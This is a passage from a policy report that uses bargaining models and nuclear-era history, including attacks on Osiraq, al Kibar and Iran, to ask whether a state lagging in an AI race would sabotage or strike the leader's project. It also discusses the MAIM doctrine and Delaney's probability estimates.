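δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *V* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. Suppose again that the total is 20 and that war would destroy a fifth of it. At even odds, each state could expect 8 from war, so peace saves 4. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 50% to 90%, the shift is about 5.7 and the states fight. If the chance will rise only to 70%, the shift is about 2.6 and they can make a deal. They could also make a deal if the rise to 90% came in four steps of ten percentage points, because no single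 step would outweigh the savings from peace.

In both of these models, each state knows exactly what is coming. But secrecy can make a gradual rise look sudden to the rival, because the two states can't adjust their bargain to progress that one of them hasn't seen.

### How much risk should the laggard accept?

A simple model can include the chance of an unseen finish. The model here is in the spirit of Fearon's and Powell's work, but neither of them published it, and its numbers are made up for illustration.

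The laggard gets *s* in each period of peace. If it strikes, it gets *w* per period for good, net of the costs of the conflict. If the leader finishes first, the laggard gets *L* per period for good. The chance that the leader will finish in the coming period is *h*, and the chance that the laggard would get enough warning to strike first is *d*. The chance of an unseen finish is therefore *h*(1 − *d*).

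Striking now is worth *w*/(1 − δ) to the laggard. If it waits one period, it gets *s*, and it can still strike afterwards unless the leader has finished unseen. Waiting is at least as good as striking if

*s* + δ[(1 − *h*(1 − *d*))*w* + *h*(1 − *d*)*L*]/(1 − δ) ≥ *w*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

(1 − δ)(*s* − *w*) ≥ δ*h*(1 − *d*)(*w* − *L*)

If the chances never change, a laggard that finds it worth waiting once will keep waiting until it gets a warning.

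Suppose *s* is 0.5, *w* is 0.3, *L* is 0.05 and δ is 0.95. Another period of peace gains the laggard 0.2. An unseen finish would lower its payoff by 0.25 in every later period, a loss worth 4.75 today. Since 0.2 is about 4.2% of 4.75, the laggard strikes once the chance of an unseen finish passes about 4.2% a period. If *h* is 10%, it waits only if *d* is at least about 58%.

In practice, *h* would probably rise as the project advanced. Suppose it is 1% in the first period, 2% in the second, and so on. For the same project, a laggard with no chance of a warning strikes in period 5, one with a 50% chance can wait until period 9, and one with an 80% chance can wait until period 22.

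In this model, a laggard attacks when it gets a warning. Better warning lets it wait until there is something to attack, but doesn't remove its motive to strike.

The 4.2% figure is sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chance of an unseen finish, per period, above which the laggard strikes |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| The leader concedes everything in dispute until it finishes (*s* = 1) | 14.7% |
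| Striking is less useful or more costly (*w* = 0.2) | 10.5% |
| The finished capability does less harm (*L* = 0.25) | 21.1% |
| The laggard cares more about the future (δ = 0.99) | 0.8% |

Even if the leader hands over everything in dispute today (*s* = 1), it can't secure peace when the chance of an unseen finish is above about 14.7%, because it can't bind itself for the time after the project is finished. Powell's condition has the same limit, because a state can't give away more than everything in the current period.

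The last row shows that a government that cares more about the future has more reason to strike, because a strike hurts the attacker immediately and benefits it only later. This may be surprising, since we usually think of patient governments as less warlike.

The example also assumes the laggard is sure that the finished capability would be decisive and that the leader would use it ruthlessly. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt both, and may also doubt that the leader is on course to build such a capability. Suppose the laggard would keep its 0.5 if the capability turned out to be harmless to it. Then it strikes only if it thinks the chance of the bad outcome is more than about 44%. If it thought there was a 60% chance that the capability would be decisive and a 70% chance that the leader would then abuse it, the combined chance would be 42%, and the laggard would wait no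 matter how little it could see.

People who write about AI fall on both sides of that line. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, gives a state that develops it alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Fearon's later argument about nuclear retaliation suggests a much lower figure.

Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. In the example, if the laggard expected ten periods at 0.05 and then a return to 0.5, waiting would be worth slightly more than striking, so the laggard would never strike.

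The laggard must also estimate how fast power is shifting. *Peaceful Uncertainty* objects that models of commitment problems usually assume that states know how power will shift. In its own model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A laggard in this position might well wait for its estimates to improve, but past capabilities are a poor guide if it fears a sudden, unprecedented acceleration.

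### How suspicion grows when there is no news

The simple model treats every period without a warning alike. A real government would keep revising its estimate of how close its rival was, and might worry more after a long time without a warning. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how a state watching a nuclear programme decides when to attack it.

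The programme has two stages. In each period it has some chance of moving from the first to the second or, if already in the second, of producing a weapon. The watcher has some chance in each period of learning which stage the programme is in. If it learns that the programme is in the second stage, it attacks immediately. If it learns that the programme is still in the first, it can relax for a while. If it learns nothing, it becomes more suspicious, and after enough such periods it may attack without any new evidence.

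Suppose, for illustration, that the programme has a 20% chance per period of reaching the second stage and then a 10% chance per period of producing a weapon. Bas and Coe's formula gives the watcher's estimate of the chance that the programme has reached the second stage: 18% after one silent period, 32% after two, 43% after three and 52% after four. A watcher that attacks once the estimate passes 50% will therefore wait four periods. There will still be a 48% chance that the programme is in its first stage, in which case the attack would start what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war.

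Silence isn't always so alarming. If the first stage is slow and the second is quick, with chances of 5% and 20%, the estimated chance that the programme has reached the second stage never goes much above 21%. This is because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, and the model assumes that everyone learns immediately when a weapon exists.

That assumption is much less safe for AI. A developer may be keeping a finished model internal, so a laggard that has heard nothing can't conclude that the leader hasn't finished. It might already be too late to strike. The second stage is also harder to define. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack an AI project, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

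According to Bas and Coe, a watcher that expects good intelligence can usually wait longer before attacking, because it may learn that the programme is still in its early stage and an attack is unnecessary. Better intelligence therefore makes mistaken wars less likely. But it often makes war more likely overall, because the watcher also catches more programmes in their second stage. If intelligence is poor and the watcher is impatient, improving it can instead make war less likely and help the programme succeed, because the watcher holds off when it learns that the programme is still in its early stage.

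Intelligence estimates seem to have affected when states considered attacking nuclear programmes. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises Bas and Coe's article, reports preventive attacks in about 6% of cases where intelligence estimates put a programme less than four years from success, compared with 1.9% where success seemed further away. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a programme seemed close.

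These figures support the idea that governments wait until a programme looks nearly finished before attacking, though even then they usually didn't attack. The evidence about timing is imperfect because Bas and Coe had mostly American intelligence estimates and had to use them for other potential attackers too.

In later work on deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal either early in a programme or when it seems nearly finished. The late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects to be offered it will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If this applied to AI, a leader might reject modest terms while its project was still young. The laggard would then have to rely on a deal in the last stage, but it might not notice when the project reached that stage.

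### Attacking a project that doesn't exist

In Bas and Coe's model, the suspected state always invests in its programme if there is no deal, so a rival can be wrong only about how far the programme has got. A rival can also be wrong about whether a programme exists at all. In the hidden-investment model mentioned earlier, which Debs and Monteiro (2014) set out in full in *Known Unknowns*, a rival that can't see whether a state is arming may attack without conclusive evidence.

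Both sides can behave sensibly and still end up in a pointless war. Suppose that an attack would leave the watcher 20 points worse off, and that a hidden project's success would leave it 80 points worse off. A watcher with no evidence should attack if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that a project exists. Always attacking and never attacking are both unstable policies, because the suspected state would build if it were never attacked, but wouldn't start a project if it were always attacked, which would leave the watcher nothing to attack. In equilibrium, the suspected state builds just often enough that a watcher with no evidence thinks the chance is 25%, and the watcher attacks some of the time. Three-quarters of its attacks without evidence are then on a state that isn't building anything.

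If the watcher lost only 10 by attacking, the share of attacks that are mistaken would rise to seven-eighths. The watcher would be willing to attack on weaker suspicion, and the greater threat of attack would deter some real projects, leaving fewer among the suspects. Better weapons for attacking secret projects could therefore increase the share of mistaken attacks.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best-known modern example of a preventive war over weapons that turned out not to exist. A mistaken strike on an AI project would probably rest on a different error, because the leader's data centres plainly exist. The laggard would most likely be wrong in thinking that they were about to produce something decisive, or that the leader meant to use it for conquest. How close an AI project is to a decisive result and what the leader intends to do with it are the hardest things to observe about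 it.

Debs and Monteiro's hopeful result, that peace prevails when the investment is fully visible, may also be less useful for AI. A government that wants a bomb mainly for its military value may give up if it knows that its rival will see the work and attack. AI companies have commercial reasons to continue, and their government has economic reasons to let them. Stopping them might take a much greater threat of attack, so even a fully visible project could go ahead and lead to conflict.

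### When secrecy makes an attack less likely

Secrecy can also protect the leader, depending on what it hides. In the simple model, hiding the project's location reduces *w*, because a strike is worth little if it misses the important sites. Hiding the project's existence reduces the laggard's estimate of *h* to nearly zero, so the laggard sees almost no threat. Hiding only its progress reduces *d*, which makes an early strike more attractive.

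AI is closer to the last of these cases, at least for the largest projects, because the laggard can see the data centres much more easily than it can judge the quality of the leader's internal models. Secrecy therefore gives the leader little protection but still creates much suspicion. The leader could protect itself better by spreading its work over sites that the laggard couldn't find, or by keeping copies of its models elsewhere, so that destroying the known sites would achieve less.

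Poor intelligence can restrain a laggard, too. A government might need to persuade its generals, allies or officials that an attack was necessary, and "we can't see what they're doing" is a weak argument for attacking a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats bad intelligence as a reason not to expect an attack, while Debs and Monteiro show how a lack of evidence can lead to one. Both could be right about different governments. A government will ask for better evidence if it thinks a mistaken war would be worse than failing to stop a rival's breakthrough, but it may decide that waiting is too dangerous if it thinks it could never recover from the breakthrough.

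Rendall and colleagues add that each side might judge the balance of power differently, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A laggard that wrongly thought it was keeping up would feel safe, while one that wrongly thought it had already fallen far behind might believe this was its last chance to act, even if nothing unusual was happening.

### How the leader's response can make things worse

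A leader that fears an attack has a reason to hide more of its work or finish sooner. Suppose the chance of completion is 6% per period and the laggard has a 40% chance of getting a warning in time. The chance of an unseen finish is then 3.6%, which is below the 4.2% limit in the example, so the laggard waits. If the leader tightens its security and halves the chance of a warning to 20%, the chance of an unseen finish rises to 4.8%, and the laggard strikes. The same thing happens if the leader keeps its security unchanged but speeds up, raising the chance of completion to 8%.

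A leader with no aggressive plans might still tighten its security to stop thieves, and a company might speed up because it has commercial competitors. The laggard sees only that it is now less likely to get a warning, or that it has less time, and it may take the change as a sign that the leader is about to attempt something it wants to hide.

A leader can avoid a strike by speeding up enough to finish before the laggard can act. In the example with dates, the laggard needs 3 months to prepare a strike. If the leader could bring the finish forward from 9 months to 6, the laggard would still have 3 months to decide. If the leader could finish in less than 3 months, the laggard could not prepare a strike in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a similar point against relying on threats to stop AI projects, since a side that finishes before the other strikes can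 prevent the strike. A leader that thinks it is close therefore has an incentive to sprint, which gives a laggard that expects a sprint reason to act before it begins.

Speeding up may leave the leader worse off. Bas and Coe find that a small increase in a programme's speed may not change when the rival attacks, in which case the programme becomes more likely to succeed. A large increase generally brings the attack forward, often by so much that the programme becomes less likely to succeed. The leader would need to know how much its rival had noticed to tell which kind of increase it was making.

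*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models similar incentives in a race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough makes the race less stable, as does the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to others, could create conditions for cooperation.

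The laggard can gain time to act by preparing a strike in advance. If it cut the preparation time from 3 months to 1, it could wait 8 months instead of 6 before committing itself, and could act on a warning that would otherwise come too late. But the leader might discover the preparations and conclude that an attack was imminent. That would give the leader a reason to attack first, even if the laggard had prepared only so that it could wait longer.

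## What happened when states suspected a rival of building a decisive weapon in secret?

States that suspected a rival of building nuclear weapons usually raced, bargained or waited. Ten states have built them, and no rival bombed their nuclear plants before the first weapon was ready. Governments did bomb nuclear plants in Iraq, Iran, Syria and German-occupied Norway, and seriously planned many more strikes that they never carried out. These cases are the closest available evidence of how a state might react to a secret AI project.

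### The first race

The Soviet Union learned from its spies in 1941 that Britain was working on an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he told his courier that a test was planned for July, so Stalin already knew about the weapon when President Truman hinted at it that month.

Stalin had good warning that the United States was about to finish an atomic bomb, and he did not attack. He had no way to reach the American plants, and until May 1945 he was fighting Germany with American help. He had started a small bomb project in 1942, and two weeks after Hiroshima he made it a top priority. This is the nuclear case most like the AI argument, since the side that was behind could see the leader pulling ahead. But because Stalin could not strike, the case is limited evidence of what a laggard would do if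 it could.

Fear of a German bomb did lead to attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how the Allies targeted a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, which they thought was the main bottleneck in Germany's programme. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943, which set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water to Germany. The Allies didn't know how long they had, and some of their scientists feared that Germany was ahead. But Germany had decided against an all-out effort in 1942, and it never came close to a bomb.

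### American talk of preventive war

After 1945, some Americans wanted to use the United States' nuclear monopoly before it ended. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

Nobody knew how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, while several leading scientists expected it to take three to five. On 1 July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after that estimate and almost four years before the date the CIA thought most probable. Even a plan to act just before the CIA's earliest date would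 have been about ten months too late.

The Soviet Union didn't announce the test. The United States found out because one of its aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific a few days later. On 20 September, while scientists were still analysing the dust, the CIA circulated another estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The test didn't end the argument for preventive war, because the Soviet Union still had very few bombs. *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, covers the next five years. Its title refers to the idea that the American nuclear lead was losing its value. In early 1950, the State Department official Paul Nitze led the team that wrote NSC-68, a strategy paper for Truman. The paper treated mid-1954 as the critical date, because the team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by then. According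 to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the chance of war had become "considerably greater" since the previous autumn.

Some officials wanted to act before that date. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to bring about peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. In a 1953 note to his Secretary of State, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union soon. But by early 1955 the Eisenhower administration had formally rejected preventive war.

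Trachtenberg shows that such thinking was much more common than historians had recognised. He also argues that the shifting balance affected American policy even though nobody ordered a strike. The United States was cautious about escalating the Korean War while it felt weak, and became more willing to take risks once its arsenal had grown.

The United States rejected preventive war for practical as well as moral reasons. In 1947 it had about a dozen atomic bombs, none of them assembled. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that the Soviet Union could keep fighting even after atomic bombs had hit seventy of its cities. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Europe in response. By the time the United States had enough bombs to do far more damage, the Soviet Union had some too.

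Eisenhower was also appalled by the number of people who would die. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought that dominating the escalation was achievable or safe. The paper argues against current American nuclear policy, but the early Cold War supports this claim. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never treated its monopoly as enough to impose its will on the Soviet Union.

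### China's bomb

President Kennedy was deeply worried about China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, his government considered options that included attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

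In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack it without provocation. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would barely change the balance of power, since the United States would remain so far ahead, and that an attack might only delay the bomb.

In 1964, American intelligence analysts underestimated how soon China would test a nuclear bomb. In late August, they saw that China's test site was nearly ready, but they doubted that China had enough material for a bomb and did not expect a test before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, using enriched uranium, which the analysts hadn't thought it could produce yet. Their mistake had little effect because President Johnson had already decided that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

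In 1969, after a border clash with China at Zhenbao, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear plants. It had helped build the plants, so it knew a lot about them. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but its arsenal was small and could do far less damage than the Soviet Union's. The two countries began border talks in October, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Soviet leaders may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate, in which case this was coercion rather than an abandoned preventive attack.

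### Iraq, Syria and Iraq again

Israel has twice attacked a nuclear reactor in a country it was not already fighting. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Israel had to act before the reactor started running, however far Iraq still was from a bomb, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

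Scholars disagree about how much the attack achieved. Iraq afterwards worked secretly on enriching uranium, and American planners entered the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty.

Syria hid its reactor inside an ordinary-looking building at al Kibar, in the desert. Israel obtained photographs of the interior in 2007 and bombed the building that September, before the reactor began operating. The United States saw much the same evidence but decided not to attack. Its analysts were confident that the building held a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, so they had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. President George W. Bush later explained that the bombing would have been easy militarily but would have caused "severe blowback" (quoted in Fuhrmann). Israel had much more to lose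 if the suspicion was right, which probably explains the different decisions better than any difference in intelligence.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over a weapons programme that no longer existed. American analysts had missed so much before 1991 that they were now readier to assume Iraq was hiding something. Suspicion also grew while inspectors were out of the country from December 1998 to November 2002, much as Bas and Coe's model would predict. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, although the State Department's analysts disagreed.

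In early March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks. The American-led search team later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

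The Iraq War resembles the mistaken attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model, but a lack of information can't fully explain it. Inspectors in Iraq were reporting that they had found nothing. The invading governments didn't trust Saddam or think inspections could settle the matter, and they had other reasons for wanting him gone.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was much easier to see than Iraq's had been. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) cites an IAEA report from May 2025 that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to the 90% used in weapons. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). Iran would have needed that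 long after deciding to build one, and neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that it had decided.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later. A parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025) reports that Israel called its attack "pre-emptive" because Iran was "closer than ever" to a nuclear weapon. As this report uses the terms, the attack was preventive, because Israel cited the danger of a future bomb rather than an imminent Iranian attack.

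Estimates of how long the strikes would delay Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in an early assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency, to "many years", in a statement by Israel's atomic energy commission. American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the strikes, which meant a delay of roughly half a year. The enriched uranium may have survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to destroy.

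The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also hadn't been able to check the stockpile of 60% enriched uranium, which inspectors should verify every month under its guidelines. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss restoring inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

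The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said that Iran had been trying to rebuild its nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) argues that there was no evidence of this, and notes that American officials gave conflicting reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles and an expected Iranian response to an Israeli attack. The association campaigns for arms control and opposed the war, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, also said in early March that he saw no organised effort to build a weapon. The 2026 war is therefore a less clear example of a preventive attack on a nuclear programme than the strikes of 2025. After two months of war, American agencies hadn't changed their estimate of how long Iran would need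 to build a weapon.

A truce in April led to an interim agreement in June, but fighting resumed in July. That month a reporter asked Trump whether Iran had moved centrifuges into a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain. He answered, "They may have, we don't have it on record," and added that the United States would probably hit the area soon anyway (Sutherland and Cleary, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*, 2026). Six months into the war, there were no talks on ending it (House of Commons Library, *Iran in 2026*, 2026). In October, Grossi said he had no evidence that Iran was repairing the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

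The attacks delayed Iran's programme, but the attackers also lost much of the warning they would have had if Iran did decide to build a bomb. In the simple model of the laggard's choice, this lowers *d*, the chance of getting warning in time, which makes another attack more tempting. A state that strikes a rival's project without destroying it may therefore soon feel that it has to strike again.

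### Which programmes do states attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of when states attack nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, and tested what made such cases more likely.

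States were more likely to target a rival's nuclear program if the two had fought before, the rival was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests were far apart. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold states back. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* records that another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result for past violent conflict. The rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't independently check which cases the data set should include.

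Few attacks were actually carried out. A companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, many of them repeated raids on the same few programmes during existing wars. With so few targets, one or two unusual cases can greatly affect the results.

The finding about retaliation seems to be better evidence about what makes governments consider an attack than about what makes them carry one out, because the 2010 data include strikes that a government planned and then dropped. A government that backed down because it feared retaliation still counts as a case. Fuhrmann says that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and that India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The study also covers only targets without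 nuclear weapons, so it can't show that a state would ignore the risk of nuclear retaliation.

States have very rarely attacked the nuclear plants of countries that already had the bomb. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Most other cases went no further than planning, as with the Soviet Union in 1969.

Kreps and Fuhrmann find that peacetime attacks modestly delayed nuclear programmes. Wartime attacks did less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target state was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A state that suspects a secret project may therefore have the best chance of delaying it early, when it has the least evidence that an attack is needed.

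### How far the comparison extends to AI

Most of the attackers were at least as strong as their targets. Israel and the United States bombed weaker states to stop them from catching up. The AI argument concerns a laggard that attacks a stronger state to stop it from pulling further ahead, and nuclear history has almost no examples of this. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis, when it had no nuclear weapons and Israel had built its first or was close to doing so. Egypt's reconnaissance flights over the site alarmed Israel and were one of several reasons it attacked first in June. The Soviet Union had a strong motive to attack in 1945 but lacked the means. Such attacks may be rare because laggards are cautious, or only because few of them have been able to strike.

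AI projects also have far more civilian uses than nuclear projects, and inspectors have no measurement like enrichment level to help them judge what a project is for. The difference is one of degree, since nuclear reactors can also serve both civilian and military purposes. Osiraq was a civilian reactor under international safeguards, but the safeguards didn't persuade Israel that it was harmless. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

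A country's first nuclear bomb didn't disarm its rivals. The United States could still destroy Soviet cities after the first Soviet test in August 1949, and Chinese cities after China's first test in October 1964, so it could tolerate both countries getting the bomb. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, in which states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others at making their adversaries give way. If a finished AI capability were decisive, the laggard couldn't safely wait and adapt, and nuclear-age restraint would be a poor guide to its behavior. The comparison is much closer if Fearon is right that states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI.

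Nuclear programmes usually end in a test that other states can detect, whereas a finished AI model can stay inside the organisation that built it. But even a nuclear weapon can be finished without other states knowing. Israel had probably built its first by 1967, although American inspectors had been visiting its nuclear site at Dimona for years, and it has never openly tested one. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before its president revealed their existence in 1993. The Soviet Union had detected preparations for a South African test in 1977 and asked the United States to help stop the programme, but other states couldn't be sure that South Africa had finished a weapon. South Africa's government had planned to reveal the bombs only in an emergency, to get Western help, and having a few secret bombs gave it no ability to disarm another state.

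## Would a lagging AI power act early, and by what means?

In the nuclear cases, laggards almost never attacked a stronger state to stop it from pulling further ahead. Some writers on AI nevertheless expect a laggard to do this, while others think war is unlikely. They disagree partly because they count different things as acting early. A laggard can speed up its own work, copy the leader's models or steal its secrets, and American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying. It can also sabotage the leader's work or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which would risk nuclear war if both states had nuclear weapons.

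### The doctrine of mutual sabotage

The best-known argument that rivals would act came in 2025 from Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate them. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert means and using physical attacks only as a last resort, and a state that expected this would hold back.

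Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As IAPS points out, they make two separate claims. The first is that the standoff is already the default. The second is that governments should try to make it more stable, because slow progress under mutual threat is the safest feasible way to reach superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a similar attraction in mutual deterrence, which would slow both sides down, whereas a race pushes each to go faster.

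The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power can wait to be attacked because enough of its weapons will survive, but under MAIM a state has to detect and stop its rival's project before the rival finishes it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of standoff may be the default, and describes its stability as dependent on each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's project. A leader that finished a decisive capability in secret would defeat the doctrine without having to withstand an attack.

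MAIM also has no clear trigger, because AI improves gradually. IAPS suggests that the leader could use salami tactics, making each training run only a little bigger than the last. MAIM may still work, because a vague threat can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. A laggard could also begin with minor attacks to show where its limits were. That would work better against a slow build-up than against a sudden leap, because the leader would need time to understand the message and respond.

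Another difficulty is that the leading projects are already running, so a laggard would often have to demand that the leader stop or slow work it had begun. That is coercion rather than deterrence, and as noted earlier, about two-thirds of such military threats since 1945 have failed.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because rivals can regard the pursuit of superintelligent dominance as an act of war. The leading state would hardly accept that description of its own companies' research. Each side could therefore enter a crisis believing it was the one defending itself.

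AI Frontiers is more persuasive on practical matters. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rival AI projects, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt a rival's technology, so neither needs a new doctrine to begin. AI Frontiers also assumes that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. These points give good reason to expect preparations for sabotage, but a government can prepare an attack for years without ever ordering it.

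### How likely is China to act?

In his IAPS review, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives his probability for each. He assumes that the United States leads and China is behind.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
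| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney uses "losing nearly all its power" to mean that the Communist Party would fall or that China would stop being a great power. His overall figure is 25%, but the 42% for the first two claims is more relevant to whether a laggard would act early, because the third claim is about the American response. These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes matter. Lowering the first two probabilities by ten percentage points each would reduce the 42% to 30%, and raising them by the same amount would increase it to 56%.

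Delaney's 42% covers cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as military strikes, so it is not the probability of a war. He thinks the milder actions are much more likely. The figure leaves out attempts that fail to cause a six-month delay, so the chance that China would at least try something should be higher than 42%.

China might notice the danger too late if American AI improved very quickly. With slower improvement, China could keep up and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

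China might not attack even if it expected the worst. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war, and because AI data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, the United States might see an attack on them as more aggressive than China intended. Or China might expect the United States to leave it alone. Delaney points out that a country with an advantage large enough to guarantee victory could still suffer serious losses in winning. The United States might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources or the remaining risk to American cities.

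China also might not be able to stop the project. The United States might continue in underground data centres or spread its training over many sites. For now, though, its computing power is concentrated in a few large sites, and moving it would take time that China could use to catch up. China could also claim to have tampered with American models. Even if the claim were false, American commanders might hesitate to use the models for anything important.

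The United States might not believe a Chinese threat, since China has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them. If the United States did believe the threat and expected to back down, Delaney thinks its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A threat meant to prevent a bid for dominance could therefore encourage the leader to make that bid in secret.

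### What do leaders in Beijing believe?

Disbelief in superintelligence may be the strongest restraint on an early attack. A government that dismisses it as science fiction has no reason to risk a war over it. Rendall and colleagues add, however, that the same complacency could lead the government to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

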